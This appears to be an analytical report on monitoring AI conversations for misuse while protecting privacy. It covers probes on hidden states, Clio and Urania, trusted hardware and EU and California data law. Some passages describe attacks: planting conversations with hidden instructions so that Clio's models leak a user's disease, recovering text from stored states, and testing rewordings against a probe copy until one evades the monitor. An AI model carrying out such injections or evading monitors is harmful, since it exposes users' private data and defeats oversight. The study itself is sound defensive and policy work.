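| Defence | Setting | Recovery of the text | MMLU accuracy |
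|---|---|---|---|
| None | | token F1 of 88.8 | 65% |
| Quantisation | 8-bit | token F1 of 88.8 | 65% |
| Quantisation | 4-bit | token F1 of 88.6 | 62% |
| Dropout | 70% or more set to zero | similarity in meaning above 70 out of 100 | close to guessing |
| Noisy embeddings | standard deviation up to 0.005 | almost unaffected | almost unaffected |
| Noisy embeddings | standard deviation 0.01 | almost unaffected | below 40% |
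| Noisy embeddings | standard deviation 0.05 or 0.1 | attack fails | close to guessing |
| Laplace noise | clipped at 200, ε = 5,000 | as effective as without noise | slightly lower |

Adding noise to the embeddings stopped the attack only at noise levels where the model did no better than guessing. With Laplace noise, lowering ε, which adds more noise, made the model perform worse before it stopped the attack.

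An ε of 5,000 is also no guarantee in any useful sense, since e^5,000 is a number with more than 2,000 digits. The real figure may be even larger. Dong and colleagues set the sensitivity at twice the clipping limit, and they seem to have chosen the limit from the largest values they observed in the states. If it applies to each number separately, the ε of 5,000 covers one number out of 4,096. (The paper also prints the noise scale as ε/Δ instead of Δ/ε. This is probably a misprint, because the results show recovery improving as ε rises.)

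With Laplace noise added, the attack that uses the model's weights produced nothing meaningful, even at the highest ε tested. Dong and colleagues suggest that the attack might work if some of the noise were removed first. A provider that tested its protection only against this attack would have wrongly concluded that its users' messages were safe.

These results are less discouraging for a monitor than for a split model. A monitor can add noise only to the copy it stores, so the user's reply does not get worse. The probe must still work on the noisy copy, however, and Dong and colleagues did not measure whether it does. Averaging a probe's score over thousands of tokens cancels out much of the noise, so there may be a level at which the probe still works but the text cannot be recovered. A provider would have to find this level by experiment, and a better translator could later recover the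 text anyway.

### Statistics on how people use AI

Differential privacy is better suited to the broader questions a safety team might ask, such as whether requests for help with cyberattacks are becoming more common, or whether medical questions set off more false alarms than others. The answers depend on totals, which no single user changes much.

*Clio* (Tamkin and colleagues, 2024) describes a system Anthropic built to find patterns in conversations without a formal privacy guarantee. One language model summarises each conversation and is told to leave out names and other identifying details. Software groups similar summaries into clusters and discards the small ones. A second model describes each remaining cluster, and a third rates the description for privacy. When the researchers audited the results for 5,000 conversations, they found no cluster with private data. The system also reconstructed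 the mix of topics in an artificial dataset with 94% accuracy.

Anthropic renamed the system Anthropic Insights in August 2026. According to Anthropic's *Enabling independent research on how people use Claude* (2026), three outside research groups have each used it to study about 250,000 conversations and have seen only the aggregated results. When the results reveal violations of its policies, Anthropic passes the aggregated data to its Safeguards team.

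Clio's privacy depends on language models following their instructions, and Annamalai, De Cristofaro and Kairouz (2026), in *CLIOPATRA*, showed how an attacker could exploit this. They ran their own copy of Clio on 1,000 public chatbot conversations and added invented medical messages as targets. The attacker knows a target's age, gender and one symptom and wants to learn the disease. If Clio discards clusters with fewer than 50 conversations, the attacker plants 49 that resemble the target's, so the target's message brings the cluster to 50 and Clio keeps it. The planted conversations contain hidden instructions for Clio's models to include the disease in the cluster's description.

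With Claude models running the system, the attacker identified the disease in 39% of cases, compared with 22% for guessing from the known facts. A more cautious attacker answered only when a description matched the target, which happened in 17% of cases, and was right every time. In a larger test with 100,000 conversations and five known symptoms, this attacker succeeded against 2% of the targets. Clio's privacy rater did not flag any of the 163 descriptions that revealed a disease.

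Anthropic's *Appendix to “Enabling independent research on how people use Claude”* (2026) calls this kind of attack possible but far too difficult for the reward. Attackers would not know the dates of a study in advance, and their planted conversations would have to survive random sampling and human review. Anthropic also gave the published clusters to privacy researchers at Imperial College London, who spent two weeks trying to identify users and failed. But the researchers worked only from finished results, so they did not test an attack that plants conversations beforehand. Anthropic's argument is reasonable for an occasional study but would be weaker if a provider published such statistics every month, because attackers would no longer need to guess the dates.

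Google's Urania follows similar steps to Clio but adds noise wherever users' data affects the result. *SHIP* (2026), a later paper on methods of this kind, describes it as a differentially private version of Clio. It works as follows:

- A language model summarises each conversation, and software turns the summary into a vector.
- A differentially private clustering algorithm chooses the centres of the clusters.
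- The system adds Laplace noise to the size of each cluster and skips those that appear too small.
- A language model picks up to five keywords per conversation from a fixed list of about 200, and the system adds noise to the keyword counts.
- Another language model describes each cluster using only its most common keywords.

The total ε is the sum of the values for these steps. The last model never receives a conversation, so a planted instruction cannot make it reveal one.

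Urania's descriptions are vaguer as a result. For a conversation in which a user asked whether the assistant spoke Russian, a version without noise gave the topic as "Russian Language Support and Communication", while Urania gave "AI-Powered Applications and Open Source Technology". On a public dataset, Liu and colleagues found that as they reduced the total ε from about 17 to about 5, the share of topics Urania captured fell from 72% to 8% and the number of clusters fell from about 3,700 to 300. They could not tell which topics had disappeared. This is a serious weakness for a safety team, because noise hides rare topics, such as a new attack that only a few people have tried.

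More data makes it easier to use a small ε. *How are viral trends different from educational and commercial uses of LLM* (Tucker-Ray, Swanberg and colleagues, 2026) applied Urania to 2.1 million conversations in which people used Google's Gemini to create or edit images. The total ε for all the published statistics was at most 0.04, so one conversation could change the probability of any result by only about 4%. The paper could still report how often people asked to change the lighting or add a person, in about 800 clusters. The noise prevented precise comparisons on some measures, such as prompt length. A provider could count types of misuse in the same way, though the study did not examine misuse.

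### Why a stated epsilon does not make data anonymous

A company's claim to use differential privacy means little unless the company gives the value of ε. Annamalai and colleagues also attacked a version of Urania with values of ε too large for serious use. When the cautious attacker named a disease, it was right 48% of the time at ε = 25 and 65% at ε = 50, again with Claude models. With Qwen models, it was right every time at ε = 50.

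European law sets no value of ε at which data becomes anonymous. Sidley's *EDPB Publishes Draft Guidelines on Anonymisation* (2026) reports that the EDPB's draft would replace a 2014 opinion. But according to digidata's *Anonymisation After SRB*, the draft does not explain when to use differential privacy, and the EDPB expects organisations to assess each case. The value of ε is only part of the evidence on whether someone could realistically identify a person.

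The law protects a person, but the ε in Google's study covers only one conversation. Someone with 100 conversations in the data could have a total ε of up to 4, which allows their data to change the probability of a result by a factor of 55. If the company publishes new statistics about the same people every month, each month's ε adds to that total.

Differential privacy also does not prevent inferences about people from general patterns. Suppose a clinic publishes statistics showing that nearly everyone who uses its app at night has insomnia. Someone who knows that a patient uses the app at night can guess that she has insomnia, even if her data was never included. The EDPB's draft lists such inferences as something to check, so a very small ε would not be enough to show that monitored states are protected.

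Hidden states stored under a patient's account number would probably remain personal data even with noise added, whatever the value of the privacy parameter ε. Data can also be anonymous without differential privacy. Anthropic assesses the results it shares with researchers against the three criteria in the EDPB's draft and does not use ε.

Making published statistics anonymous does not anonymize the conversations behind them. Urania protects only what leaves the system, and Liu and colleagues acknowledge that it does not address the risks of collecting the conversations in one place. A provider could reduce those risks by computing its statistics every day and then deleting the conversations, but it could not later search them for an attack it had not thought to count.

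## Whether evaluation on the device or in memory can replace storage

A monitor can evaluate a conversation while the model is still answering, so the software can delete the conversation immediately afterwards instead of at the end of the day. The evaluation can run in the provider's ordinary memory, on the user's device, inside trusted hardware, or across several organisations that each hold a fragment of the data that is meaningless on its own. Methods that leave less data for a thief or a court to obtain also leave less for an investigator to check later.

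### In the provider's memory

Google's probes for Gemini show that a monitor can work without storing hidden states. Kramár and colleagues tested them on requests asking Gemini 2.5 Flash for help with cyberattacks. The design they selected passes each token's hidden state through a small neural network to obtain a score and a weight. It then computes a weighted average of the scores in every window of ten tokens and compares the highest average with a threshold. After that comparison, the monitor no longer needs the hidden states.

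The researchers set the threshold by counting a false alarm on an ordinary prompt ten times as heavily as a missed attack, because attacks are rare. The table compares the probe with Gemini 2.5 Flash itself, prompted to classify the text.

| Test prompts | Error | Probe | Gemini 2.5 Flash |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary coding requests, short | false alarm | 0.7% | 0.3% |
| Ordinary coding requests, very long | false alarm | 1.2% | 0.7% |
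| Harmless questions about cybersecurity | false alarm | 6.7% | 14.1% |
| Short attacks | missed | 8.6% | 8.6% |
| Attacks inside long prompts | missed | 3.0% | 6.1% |
| Attacks built up over several turns | missed | 26.3% | 13.5% |
| Attacks rewritten as stories | missed | 42.5% | 20.7% |

The probe's overall error was slightly higher than the language model's, but the probe cost less than a ten-thousandth as much to run. These findings informed the probes Google deployed, so error rates in production may differ.

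Even a low false-alarm rate is a problem if only the score is stored. If ten attacks were mixed into a million ordinary prompts, the probe would catch about nine and raise about 7,000 false alarms, at the table's rates for short prompts. A reviewer who had the scores but not the text could not tell the attacks from the false alarms.

One remedy is to review doubtful cases before deleting them. Kramár and colleagues accepted the probe's result in clear cases and sent the uncertain ones, about 8% of prompts, to Gemini 2.5 Flash. The combination made fewer errors than either classifier alone, although the margins of error were wide. The second model can process the text while it is still in memory, so this review needs no storage, though review by a person usually does.

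Undercurrent, Khatri's library, lets other operators run probes in a similar way. In one test, a probe stopped GPT-2 after one token of its reply to an insult. On a laptop processor, eight neural-network probes added 1.28 milliseconds per token, or about 2.7%. Khatri has not yet measured the overhead on the graphics processors that large models need.

The library's logs describe a state only by its shape and data type. An entry for the patient's message would record that the state had 4,096 values, which is true of every message to that model. An investigator could learn the verdict but nothing about the reasons for it.

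The investigator might not know whether the probe examined the whole message. When Khatri attached a deliberately slow probe that ran alongside the model, the library discarded about half of the 1,008 states to avoid delaying the reply. Another setting kept every state but halved the model's speed. The library counts the states it discards, so an operator who keeps only scores should keep this count too.

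Deletion also has to cover data that reaches the disk. The library copies states from the graphics processor into ordinary memory, which an operating system may write to disk when space runs short or a program crashes. If the library cannot deliver an alert, it saves the alert in a local file. While the monitor is running, the provider and its cloud host can still read the message, and only their own policies prevent them from changing the software to save it.

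### On the user's device

If the model runs on the patient's phone or laptop, a monitor can run beside it, and neither the message nor the states need to leave the device. The monitor can send the provider a score, or show the patient a warning and send nothing. Anyone investigating later would have to ask the patient for the device.

A linear probe for Llama-3-8B has 4,096 weights and takes up about 8 KB at two bytes each, while the model's eight billion parameters take up 16 GB. Rounding the parameters to 4 bits reduces that to about 4 GB, which is still too much for many phones. A probe also works only with the model it was trained on, so a phone cannot run a probe for Claude or Gemini unless Anthropic or Google puts the model itself on the phone. On-device monitoring is therefore least available for the most capable models, the ones safety teams worry about most.

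The owner of the device can also switch the monitor off. Someone who wants help with a poisoning can alter the app to report a harmless score every time, or download the open model and run it without the app. Monitoring on the device suits risks that the user also wants to avoid, such as a wrong dose in the model's advice, but it offers little protection against misuse by the user.

An attacker who leaves the monitor in place can still use a copy of the probe to test rewordings of a request until one scores below the threshold, and the provider never sees the failed attempts. In Google's tests, the probe missed 42% of attacks that a language model had rewritten as stories, even though the model had no feedback from the probe.

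In the EU, software on a user's device must also comply with Article 5(3) of the ePrivacy Directive, best known for cookie banners. It requires consent for storing information on the device or for "the gaining of access to information already stored" there (quoted in Hunton's *EDPB Publishes Guidelines to Clarify Scope of EU Cookie Notice*). Consent is not required when the storage or access is solely for transmitting a communication or is strictly necessary to provide a service the user has explicitly requested. The Court of Justice held in *Planet49* (2019) that Article 5(3) applies whether or not the information is personal data, so making the score anonymous does not avoid the rule.

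The EDPB adopted the final version of its guidelines on this rule in October 2024. The guidelines cover local processing, according to Digital Policy Alert's *Adopted EDPB Guidelines 2/2023 on technical scope of Art. 5(3)*. Mondaq's *EDPB reiterates its broad reading of the cookie rule* (2023) describes their interpretation of "storage", "information" and "access" as very wide. Under that interpretation, installing the monitor on the patient's phone probably counts as storing information, and sending the score to the provider probably counts as gaining access to information. A check for dangerous doses might be necessary for the medical advice the patient requested. A check for cyberattacks mainly serves the provider and the public, so the app would probably have to ask for consent, and an attacker could refuse.

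The Digital Omnibus would amend this directive as well as the GDPR, as White reports, but the existing rule still applies.

Split inference runs the first few layers on the device and the rest on a server, so it does not qualify as evaluation on the device. *LLM-Redactor* (2026), a comparison of eight privacy techniques, identifies the privacy risk of split inference as someone decoding the transmitted states. The patient's message would cross the network as 34 MB of states. The device could run a probe on its own layers and send only the score for monitoring, but the server would still need the states to write the reply.

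### In trusted hardware

Large models need powerful servers, so the patient's message usually has to be sent to one. A trusted execution environment is meant to make that server nearly as private as the patient's own device. *Confidential Inference Systems* (2025), by Anthropic and the AI security company Pattern Labs, describes how this can work for language models.

The hardware isolates part of the computer's memory so that even the operating system cannot read it, and disables debugging tools that could reveal what the program is doing. When the program starts, the hardware hashes its code and signs an attestation, a statement containing this hash and a public key whose private counterpart exists only inside the isolated area. The patient's app checks the signature, compares the hash with that of the published program and encrypts the message with the public key. The program decrypts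 the message inside the isolated area and runs the model and the probe there, so only the encrypted reply and the score need to leave it.

Most of a language model's computation runs on separate graphics processors, so the isolation has to extend to them. Nvidia's H100 supports this directly. If a processor does not, engineers can reserve it for the isolated program, but Pattern Labs and Anthropic warn that this approach is "not airtight" because the data travels to the processor unencrypted.

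With this hardware, the patient no longer has to trust the cloud host's ordinary staff. But the chip maker must still protect its signing keys, and someone competent must read the source code to confirm that the program does not save messages. The published code must also match the program that is running. Outsiders can check this most easily if recompiling the code produces an identical file.

Attestation also can't show what a monitor measures if the monitor's weights are encrypted. In Pattern Labs and Anthropic's design, the program is open to inspection but the model's weights arrive encrypted. A provider would want to encrypt its probe's weights too, so that attackers could not study them. A probe for cyberattacks and a probe for depression could then run on identical code with different weights. The patient could verify that only a score leaves the hardware, without knowing whether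 the score measures depression.

The hardware has also failed in practice. *Crossroads* (2026), a paper on blockchain software, cites recent work that extracted secrets from widely used products and forged attestations. In 2025, researchers used equipment costing less than $1,000 to break protections made by Intel, AMD and Nvidia. They needed physical access to the machines, which a cloud host has. *Making AI-Assisted Grant Evaluation Auditable without Exposing the Model* (2026) treats an attestation as evidence whose strength depends on the hardware, the manufacturer's signing system and an up-to-date record of what the program should look like.

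An attestation can still help an investigator. Jin, Duan and colleagues (2026), in *Proof-of-Guardrail in AI Agents and What (Not) to Trust from It*, ran an AI agent and a safety filter on Amazon's version of this hardware. Each attestation could include a hash of the user's message and the reply. If a provider kept only this hash and the score, a patient who had saved the conversation could present it later, and anyone could confirm that the filter had checked that exact conversation. (The hash should include a random value that only the patient keeps. Otherwise, someone could guess a predictable message, such as a standard sentence with an HIV result, and test the guess.)

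Jin and colleagues simulated 210 attacks that altered the filter's code, the attestation or the reply, and verification detected all of them. The hardware made the software 25% to 38% slower. It also cost 18.5 times as much per hour as an ordinary small machine, mainly because the whole program has to fit in memory.

The experiment tested honesty rather than privacy. Its software called outside services for all its language models, so the messages left the protected hardware. An attestation also proves only that a filter ran, not how well it worked. The content filter in the experiment, Llama Guard 3, caught just 54% of unsafe content.

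### Across several organisations

Secure multi-party computation relies on mathematics instead of special hardware. In the protocol that He and colleagues designed for checking hiring software, an independent third party asks applicants for sensitive data only after they know whether they got the job, so that refusing cannot hurt their chances.

The third party converts each answer into a number, adds a random number to it and sends the sum to the employer. It keeps the negative of the random number and deletes the original answer. Suppose 1 stands for a woman and 0 for a man:

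| Applicant | Value | Random number | Employer's share | Third party's share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1 | 40 | 41 | −40 |
| B | 0 | 12 | 12 | −12 |
| C | 1 | 75 | 76 | −75 |
| Total | 2 | | 129 | −127 |

The two totals, 129 and −127, add up to 2, the number of women. The employer has not learned any applicant's sex, and the third party has kept no record of it. Real systems make the numbers wrap around at a fixed limit, like hours on a clock, so that a single share reveals nothing. To compare how often women and men get interviews, the two computers must also exchange more masked numbers so they can multiply and compare the hidden values. Applicants who decline to answer get a dummy value, so the employer cannot tell who took part.

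The employment platform that tested the protocol processed 1.78 million applications in about 46 minutes on a cluster of up to 12 machines. A data scientist built the system in about five months, with help from colleagues. On artificial data, the results were almost identical to those of an ordinary calculation.

But the trial did not test the separation on which the privacy guarantee depends. The platform acted as the third party itself, so one company held both shares, and anyone with both can add them together. The trial also used only age and gender, which avoided the GDPR's rules on sensitive data.

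Unlike the other methods, this protocol keeps the input, in the form of shares. The two organisations could use the shares later to answer a new question, as long as both agreed and the question fitted the stored categories. This reuse would help an investigator, but it requires retaining the shares, which together remain sensitive data about the applicants.

The same technique works for a linear probe, because its score is also a sum. In the earlier example, the hidden state was (2, 1, 0.5) and the weights were (0.5, −1, 2). The patient's device could split the state into (7, −3, 4) and (−5, 4, −3.5) and send one part to each of two servers. Each server would multiply its part by the weights and add the products. The servers would get 14.5 and −13.5, which add up to 1, the score of the original state. But the device would have to run much of the model to obtain the state. Google's better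 probes also contain neural networks, which are harder to run on split data.

Research systems can run an entire language model across two servers that do not see the prompt. *FuseFSS* (2026) makes this more efficient, but its impact statement warns that private inference may complicate monitoring that depends on seeing users' queries. It suggests controlling access and checking the model's outputs instead.

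Homomorphic encryption lets a server compute on data it cannot decrypt. According to *LLM-Redactor*, it makes a full language model 10,000 to 100,000 times slower, but small calculations are practical. Luo, Ma and colleagues (2026), in *When Safety Checks Become Privacy Risks*, used it to let an outside auditor check an AI agent's actions, such as sending an email, before the agent carries them out.

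The user's software condenses the task, the proposed action and the relevant history into a list of numbers and encrypts it. The auditor compares the encrypted list with encrypted examples of unsafe actions and returns the similarities, still encrypted. The user's software decrypts them and blocks the action if the highest similarity is above a threshold. With lists of 256 numbers and 16 examples, each comparison took 0.176 seconds. On 1,252 proposed actions, the system had an average F1 score of 0.840, where 1 means no false alarms and no misses. Encryption did not change the decision in any of 760 measurements.

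The auditor learns neither the message nor the verdict, so only the user's side could later explain why the software blocked an action. A malicious user could also ignore the result. Luo and colleagues acknowledge that the user's software could reconstruct the auditor's examples by submitting carefully chosen inputs, and an attacker could use those examples to learn what to avoid.

### What discarded evidence can no longer settle

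| Where the check happens | What is exposed | To whom | What an investigator can check |
|---|---|---|---|
| Provider's memory | Message and states, briefly | Provider and cloud host | The score |
| User's device | A score, or nothing | Provider | Whatever the user has kept |
| Trusted hardware | A score, if the hardware and code are sound | Provider | The score, which program ran, and whether a saved conversation matches the hash |
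| Several organisations | The result, and shares that are meaningless alone | Each participant | New questions that all participants agree to compute |

A provider that discards the input immediately still needs a legal basis under the GDPR and, for the patient's symptoms, an exception under Article 9. It may also lack the evidence to settle a dispute.

Suppose the provider suspends the patient's account because a probe gave her question about tablets a score of 0.93, and she appeals a week later. If the provider has kept only the score, it can neither explain the suspension nor find out whether it was a mistake. The patient could send in her own copy of the message, but without a hash of the original, the provider could not be sure that the two matched. It would be fairer to keep flagged messages until the time for an appeal has passed. At a false-alarm rate of 0.7%, a clinic with 10,000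 harmless messages a month would have to keep about 70 of them and could delete the rest at once.

Auditors can test a monitor without any user's data by sending it attacks and harmless prompts they have written themselves. But the results may not show how the monitor performs on real requests. Kramár and colleagues measured false alarms partly on stored user traffic from which Google had removed personal details. A provider could keep a small random sample of real requests for such tests, but it would do little to help find missed attacks. If one prompt in 100,000 is an attack, a sample of 10,000 will probably contain none.

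Deletion does the most harm when developers discover a new kind of attack. They can train a probe to detect it from then on, but they can find out whether anyone had already used it only if a customer kept the earlier conversations.

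## Whether risk scores and alerts are personal data too

A provider may delete a patient's message as soon as a probe has scored it, but keep the score of 0.93 under her account number. EU law usually treats that score as personal data, even though it contains none of her words, because personal data includes judgements about people as well as facts they have disclosed.

### An examiner's comments and a case officer's reasoning

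In 2010 Peter Nowak, a trainee accountant in Ireland who had failed an exam, asked the accountancy institute for all the personal data it held about him. The institute withheld his exam script, and the Irish Data Protection Commissioner took the view that exam scripts were not generally personal data. The Court of Justice of the European Union held in *Peter Nowak v Data Protection Commissioner* (2017) that a candidate's answers and the examiner's comments on them are both the candidate's personal data. Opinions and assessments are personal data if their content, purpose or effect links them to a particular person.

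The patient's score meets all three of these alternative tests. It estimates what she is trying to do, the provider uses it to assess her request, and she may lose her account because of it. The probe scored a message rather than a person, but the examiner also marked a script, and the Court still treated the comments as information about the candidate. It did not matter whether the examiner knew whose script it was, because the institute could look up the candidate's number. A provider can likewise look up an account number, even if the probe has no access to customer records.

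In an earlier case, *YS v Minister voor Immigratie, Integratie en Asiel* (2014), the Court of Justice of the European Union limited what counts as personal data. Three applicants for Dutch residence permits had asked to see the "minute", an internal document in which a case officer explains a proposed decision. A minute contains facts such as the applicant's religion and ethnicity, followed by a legal analysis of a few sentences to several pages. The court held that the facts were personal data but the legal analysis in itself was not. It reasoned that the analysis was at most information about how the authority had applied the law, and that an applicant could not check its accuracy and have it corrected.

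A provider could argue that an alert is a legal analysis too, because it applies a usage policy to a message. This argument might work for a reviewer's note on whether the policy forbids questions about lethal doses, but it is unconvincing for the score, which is a prediction about the user and can be factually wrong. *Nowak* cites *YS* as a contrast, because an exam candidate may have reason to check an examiner's comments or have them erased.

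### An account, a company and a count

An alert filed under a user's account is personal data for the provider, which can find out whose account it is. If the French clinic's provider sends such an alert to California, the GDPR's transfer rules apply. The GDPR can also cover records that contain no customer content, although a contract may suggest otherwise. For example, the "system data" that OpenAI leaves out of its regional storage contains no customer content but includes profiles of end users, which are personal data.

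Suppose instead that the alert reads "cyberattack, high" and names only a bank with 40,000 employees. The GDPR does not protect companies, and the provider may have no realistic way to learn which employee was responsible. If the provider keeps only the category and severity, it has a good argument that the record is not personal data. But the monitor sends the bank a fuller alert, which the bank's security team can match with its own logs to find the employee. On the EDPB's reading of the *Scania* judgment, that would make the fuller alert personal data for the transfer, and indirectly for the sender too. If the customer is a doctor who works alone, even the short record can identify her.

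A monthly count of 300 flagged users out of 10,000 normally identifies nobody. Counts for small groups are riskier. If a clinic reports one alert for a day when only one of its six doctors was working, the count reveals who triggered it. Adding random noise can protect such counts, but it would make most individual alerts useless. The provider must also comply with the GDPR when producing the count, because it first has to score each user's messages.

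### When a score amounts to a decision

Article 22 of the GDPR restricts decisions that rely solely on automated processing and have legal or similarly significant effects on a person. According to Verfassungsblog's *To Score Is to Decide* (2023), the Court of Justice first had the chance to interpret Article 22 in a case about credit scores. A lender had refused a woman, known as OQ, a loan after the German credit agency SCHUFA supplied negative information about her. SCHUFA told her the score and outlined its method, but refused to reveal the factors and their weights, which it considered trade secrets. It also said that its customers made the actual decisions.

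In *OQ v Land Hessen* (2023), the Court of Justice of the European Union held that producing a score is itself an automated decision if the recipient "draws strongly" on it. The German court had found that banks refused a loan in almost all cases when the score was too low. A narrower reading would have left people like OQ without an explanation. SCHUFA, which calculated the score, would not have owed her one because it had not made the decision, and the bank could not have given one because it did not know SCHUFA's method.

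The same reasoning could apply to AI monitoring. If an employer dismissed staff almost every time an AI provider sent a high-severity alert, the alert could itself be the decision. The provider might then owe an explanation to an employee it had never dealt with. Blocking one reply probably wouldn't count as a similarly significant effect, but cutting a patient off from her clinic's medical advice could well count. Suspending an ordinary chatbot account is harder to classify.

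Where Article 22 applies, it prohibits the decision unless one of three exceptions is available:

- The decision is necessary for a contract with the person.
- EU or national law authorises it and provides safeguards.
- The person has explicitly consented.

A provider that relies on a contract or consent must still let the person obtain human intervention, give their side and contest the decision. If the decision relies on health data, the provider needs explicit consent or a law serving a substantial public interest. The GDPR's recitals say a law could authorise automated decisions to keep a service secure and reliable, but a provider's terms of service don't count as a law.

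A provider can avoid the prohibition by having a person make the decision, as long as that person can realistically disagree with the alert. A reviewer who sees only "cyberattack, high" has little basis for doing so. Hiding conversations from the provider's staff therefore protects users' privacy but makes meaningful human review harder, unless the customer's own staff review the alerts.

The European Commission's Digital Omnibus proposed a change to Article 22. In *The Digital Omnibus*, EDRi, a network of digital-rights groups, said the change would weaken the article and reported that a draft compromise among the member states had dropped it. The existing article remains in force.

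### When an alert suggests a crime

Article 10 of the GDPR allows the processing of data about criminal convictions and offences only under the control of an official authority, or where EU or national law authorises it with appropriate safeguards, so a private company's legitimate interest is not enough. The article does not specify whether a mere suspicion counts as such data. In *GC and Others* (2019), the Court of Justice held that information about criminal proceedings does, even if the proceedings never established that the person committed the offence. An alert, by contrast, comes before anyone has accused the user of anything.

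A score for "likely misuse" probably falls outside Article 10, because breaking a usage policy is not usually a crime. Article 10 is much more likely to cover a file prepared for the police that says a named user tried to break into a hospital's network. Replacing "cyberattack" with "category 4" would make little difference if everyone who handles the alerts knows what the code means. Describing a suspected offence more precisely makes an alert more useful to an investigator, but it also strengthens the case for applying Article 10. A cautious provider would record what the monitor detected and make no accusation until someone has examined the evidence.

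### Nine true alerts and a thousand false ones

This caution has a practical reason. Suppose a monitor checks one million conversations, ten of which involve misuse. It detects 90% of the misuse and wrongly flags 0.1% of the harmless conversations.

| | Alert | No alert | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Misuse | 9 | 1 | 10 |
| Harmless | about 1,000 | about 998,990 | 999,990 |

The probability that an alert is correct is

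9 / (9 + 1,000) ≈ 0.9%.

More than 99% of the alerts therefore concern harmless conversations, even though the monitor's false-positive rate is a seventh of that of Google's probe on short coding requests. For half the alerts to be correct, the monitor would have to wrongly flag only about nine in every million harmless conversations.

A second check greatly reduces the number of false alerts. If it confirms 90% of the true alerts and only 1% of the false ones, about eight true alerts and ten false ones remain. The improvement would be smaller if both checks made the same mistakes, for example because the word "overdose" triggered both.

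Under Article 5, personal data must be accurate. *Nowak* explains that accuracy depends on the purpose of the data. A wrong exam answer is not inaccurate data, because the script is supposed to show what the candidate knew. The data would be inaccurate if the institute had mixed up two scripts, or if a comment did not reflect what the examiner thought. By analogy, a record that "the probe returned 0.93" is accurate if the probe did return 0.93, and the patient cannot demand a lower number. But a record that "this user tried to poison someone" is inaccurate if she was asking about her own prescription. A provider can reduce the risk of inaccuracy by storing the probe's version and expected error rate with each alert, marking the alert as unreviewed, and correcting or deleting it if a reviewer finds the message harmless.

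If the text is gone, the provider cannot tell whether the patient's alert is one of the nine correct ones or one of the thousand false ones. The provider also bears the burden of demonstrating compliance with the accuracy principle. Since the odds are more than 100 to 1 against any single alert being correct, it should normally withdraw an alert that a user contests and it cannot support. Some attackers would also appeal and benefit from this rule. Reviewing the text would be better, and at five minutes each, all 1,009 alerts would take only about 84 hours.

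In *Nowak*, the Court also said that an institute generally no longer needs identifiable scripts and comments once the exam procedure has closed and nobody can challenge the result. This reasoning suggests that a provider should delete both the alert and the flagged text once the deadline for appeals has passed. Pogorelec reports that the alerts in Anthropic's system for customer-held storage contain no prompts or replies. An employee would therefore have to take a dispute to the employer, which holds the conversation, and could use the right of access to request a copy of their own messages.

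### California's rule on inferences

The California Consumer Privacy Act's definition of personal information expressly includes inferences that a business draws from other personal information "to create a profile about a consumer", which can reflect things such as the consumer's behaviour, attitudes or predispositions. *Opinion No. 20-303* (Bonta and Lee, 2022), from the state attorney general's office, concludes that consumers may see inferences a business has generated itself, unless the business can show that an exception applies. Davis Wright Tremaine's *California Attorney General Issues Opinion Interpreting "Inferences" Under CCPA* (2022) describes it as the office's first opinion interpreting the act. Courts take such opinions seriously but are not bound by them.

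Not every inference qualifies. Bonta and Lee describe a business that works out a customer's nine-digit zip code to make a delivery and then deletes it. The business does not have to disclose the code because it has not used it to predict anything about the customer. A score used to block one reply and then deleted is similar. But a running total used to mark an account as a likely attacker predicts the user's propensities, which is what the opinion means by a profile. A provider might argue that a saved score used for a single decision falls between these two cases, but the general definition of personal information probably covers any score linked to an account.

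The opinion also rejects the argument that a business has not "collected" an inference it produced itself. The right to know covers information collected about the consumer from any source, so it is broader than the right to deletion. A Californian may therefore have a right to see a risk score but not to have it deleted. If the score is wrong, they can instead invoke the right to correct inaccurate information, which voters added to the law in 2020.

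### What a signal reveals, and to whom

Supporters of minimal retention can accept all this and still prefer storing alerts to storing text. An alert with eight possible categories and four levels of severity has only 32 possible values, while the patient's message contains her symptoms and perhaps her name, so someone who stole the alerts would learn much less about her. Deleting alerts sooner also reduces the number of false ones a provider holds. If the monitor checked a million conversations every month, a provider that kept alerts for two years would hold about 24,000 false ones, compared with about 1,000 if it deleted them after a month.

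However, the category of a alert matters as much as its size. A "suicide risk" label takes up only a few bytes, but it is probably health data under the GDPR when attached to a patient's account. A false alert for child abuse could do more damage than the harmless conversation that triggered it, and it would be harder to disprove if the conversation had not been kept.

Disclosing scores could also help an attacker, who could send 500 versions of a forbidden request, ask for the scores and learn which wording came closest to passing. In the EU, the provider can invoke the protection for other people's rights in Article 15(4). As *Nowak* notes, member states may also restrict access by law to protect important public interests, but a provider cannot create such a restriction itself. In California, Bonta and Lee distinguish between a secret algorithm, which a business may withhold, and its result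 for one consumer, which it generally must disclose. A business that claims a trade secret must explain why rather than make a blanket assertion.

The provider can avoid much of this conflict by deleting exact scores after each decision and keeping only the alerts. An attacker who made an access request would then learn which messages triggered an alert, but may already know this because the model refused to answer them.
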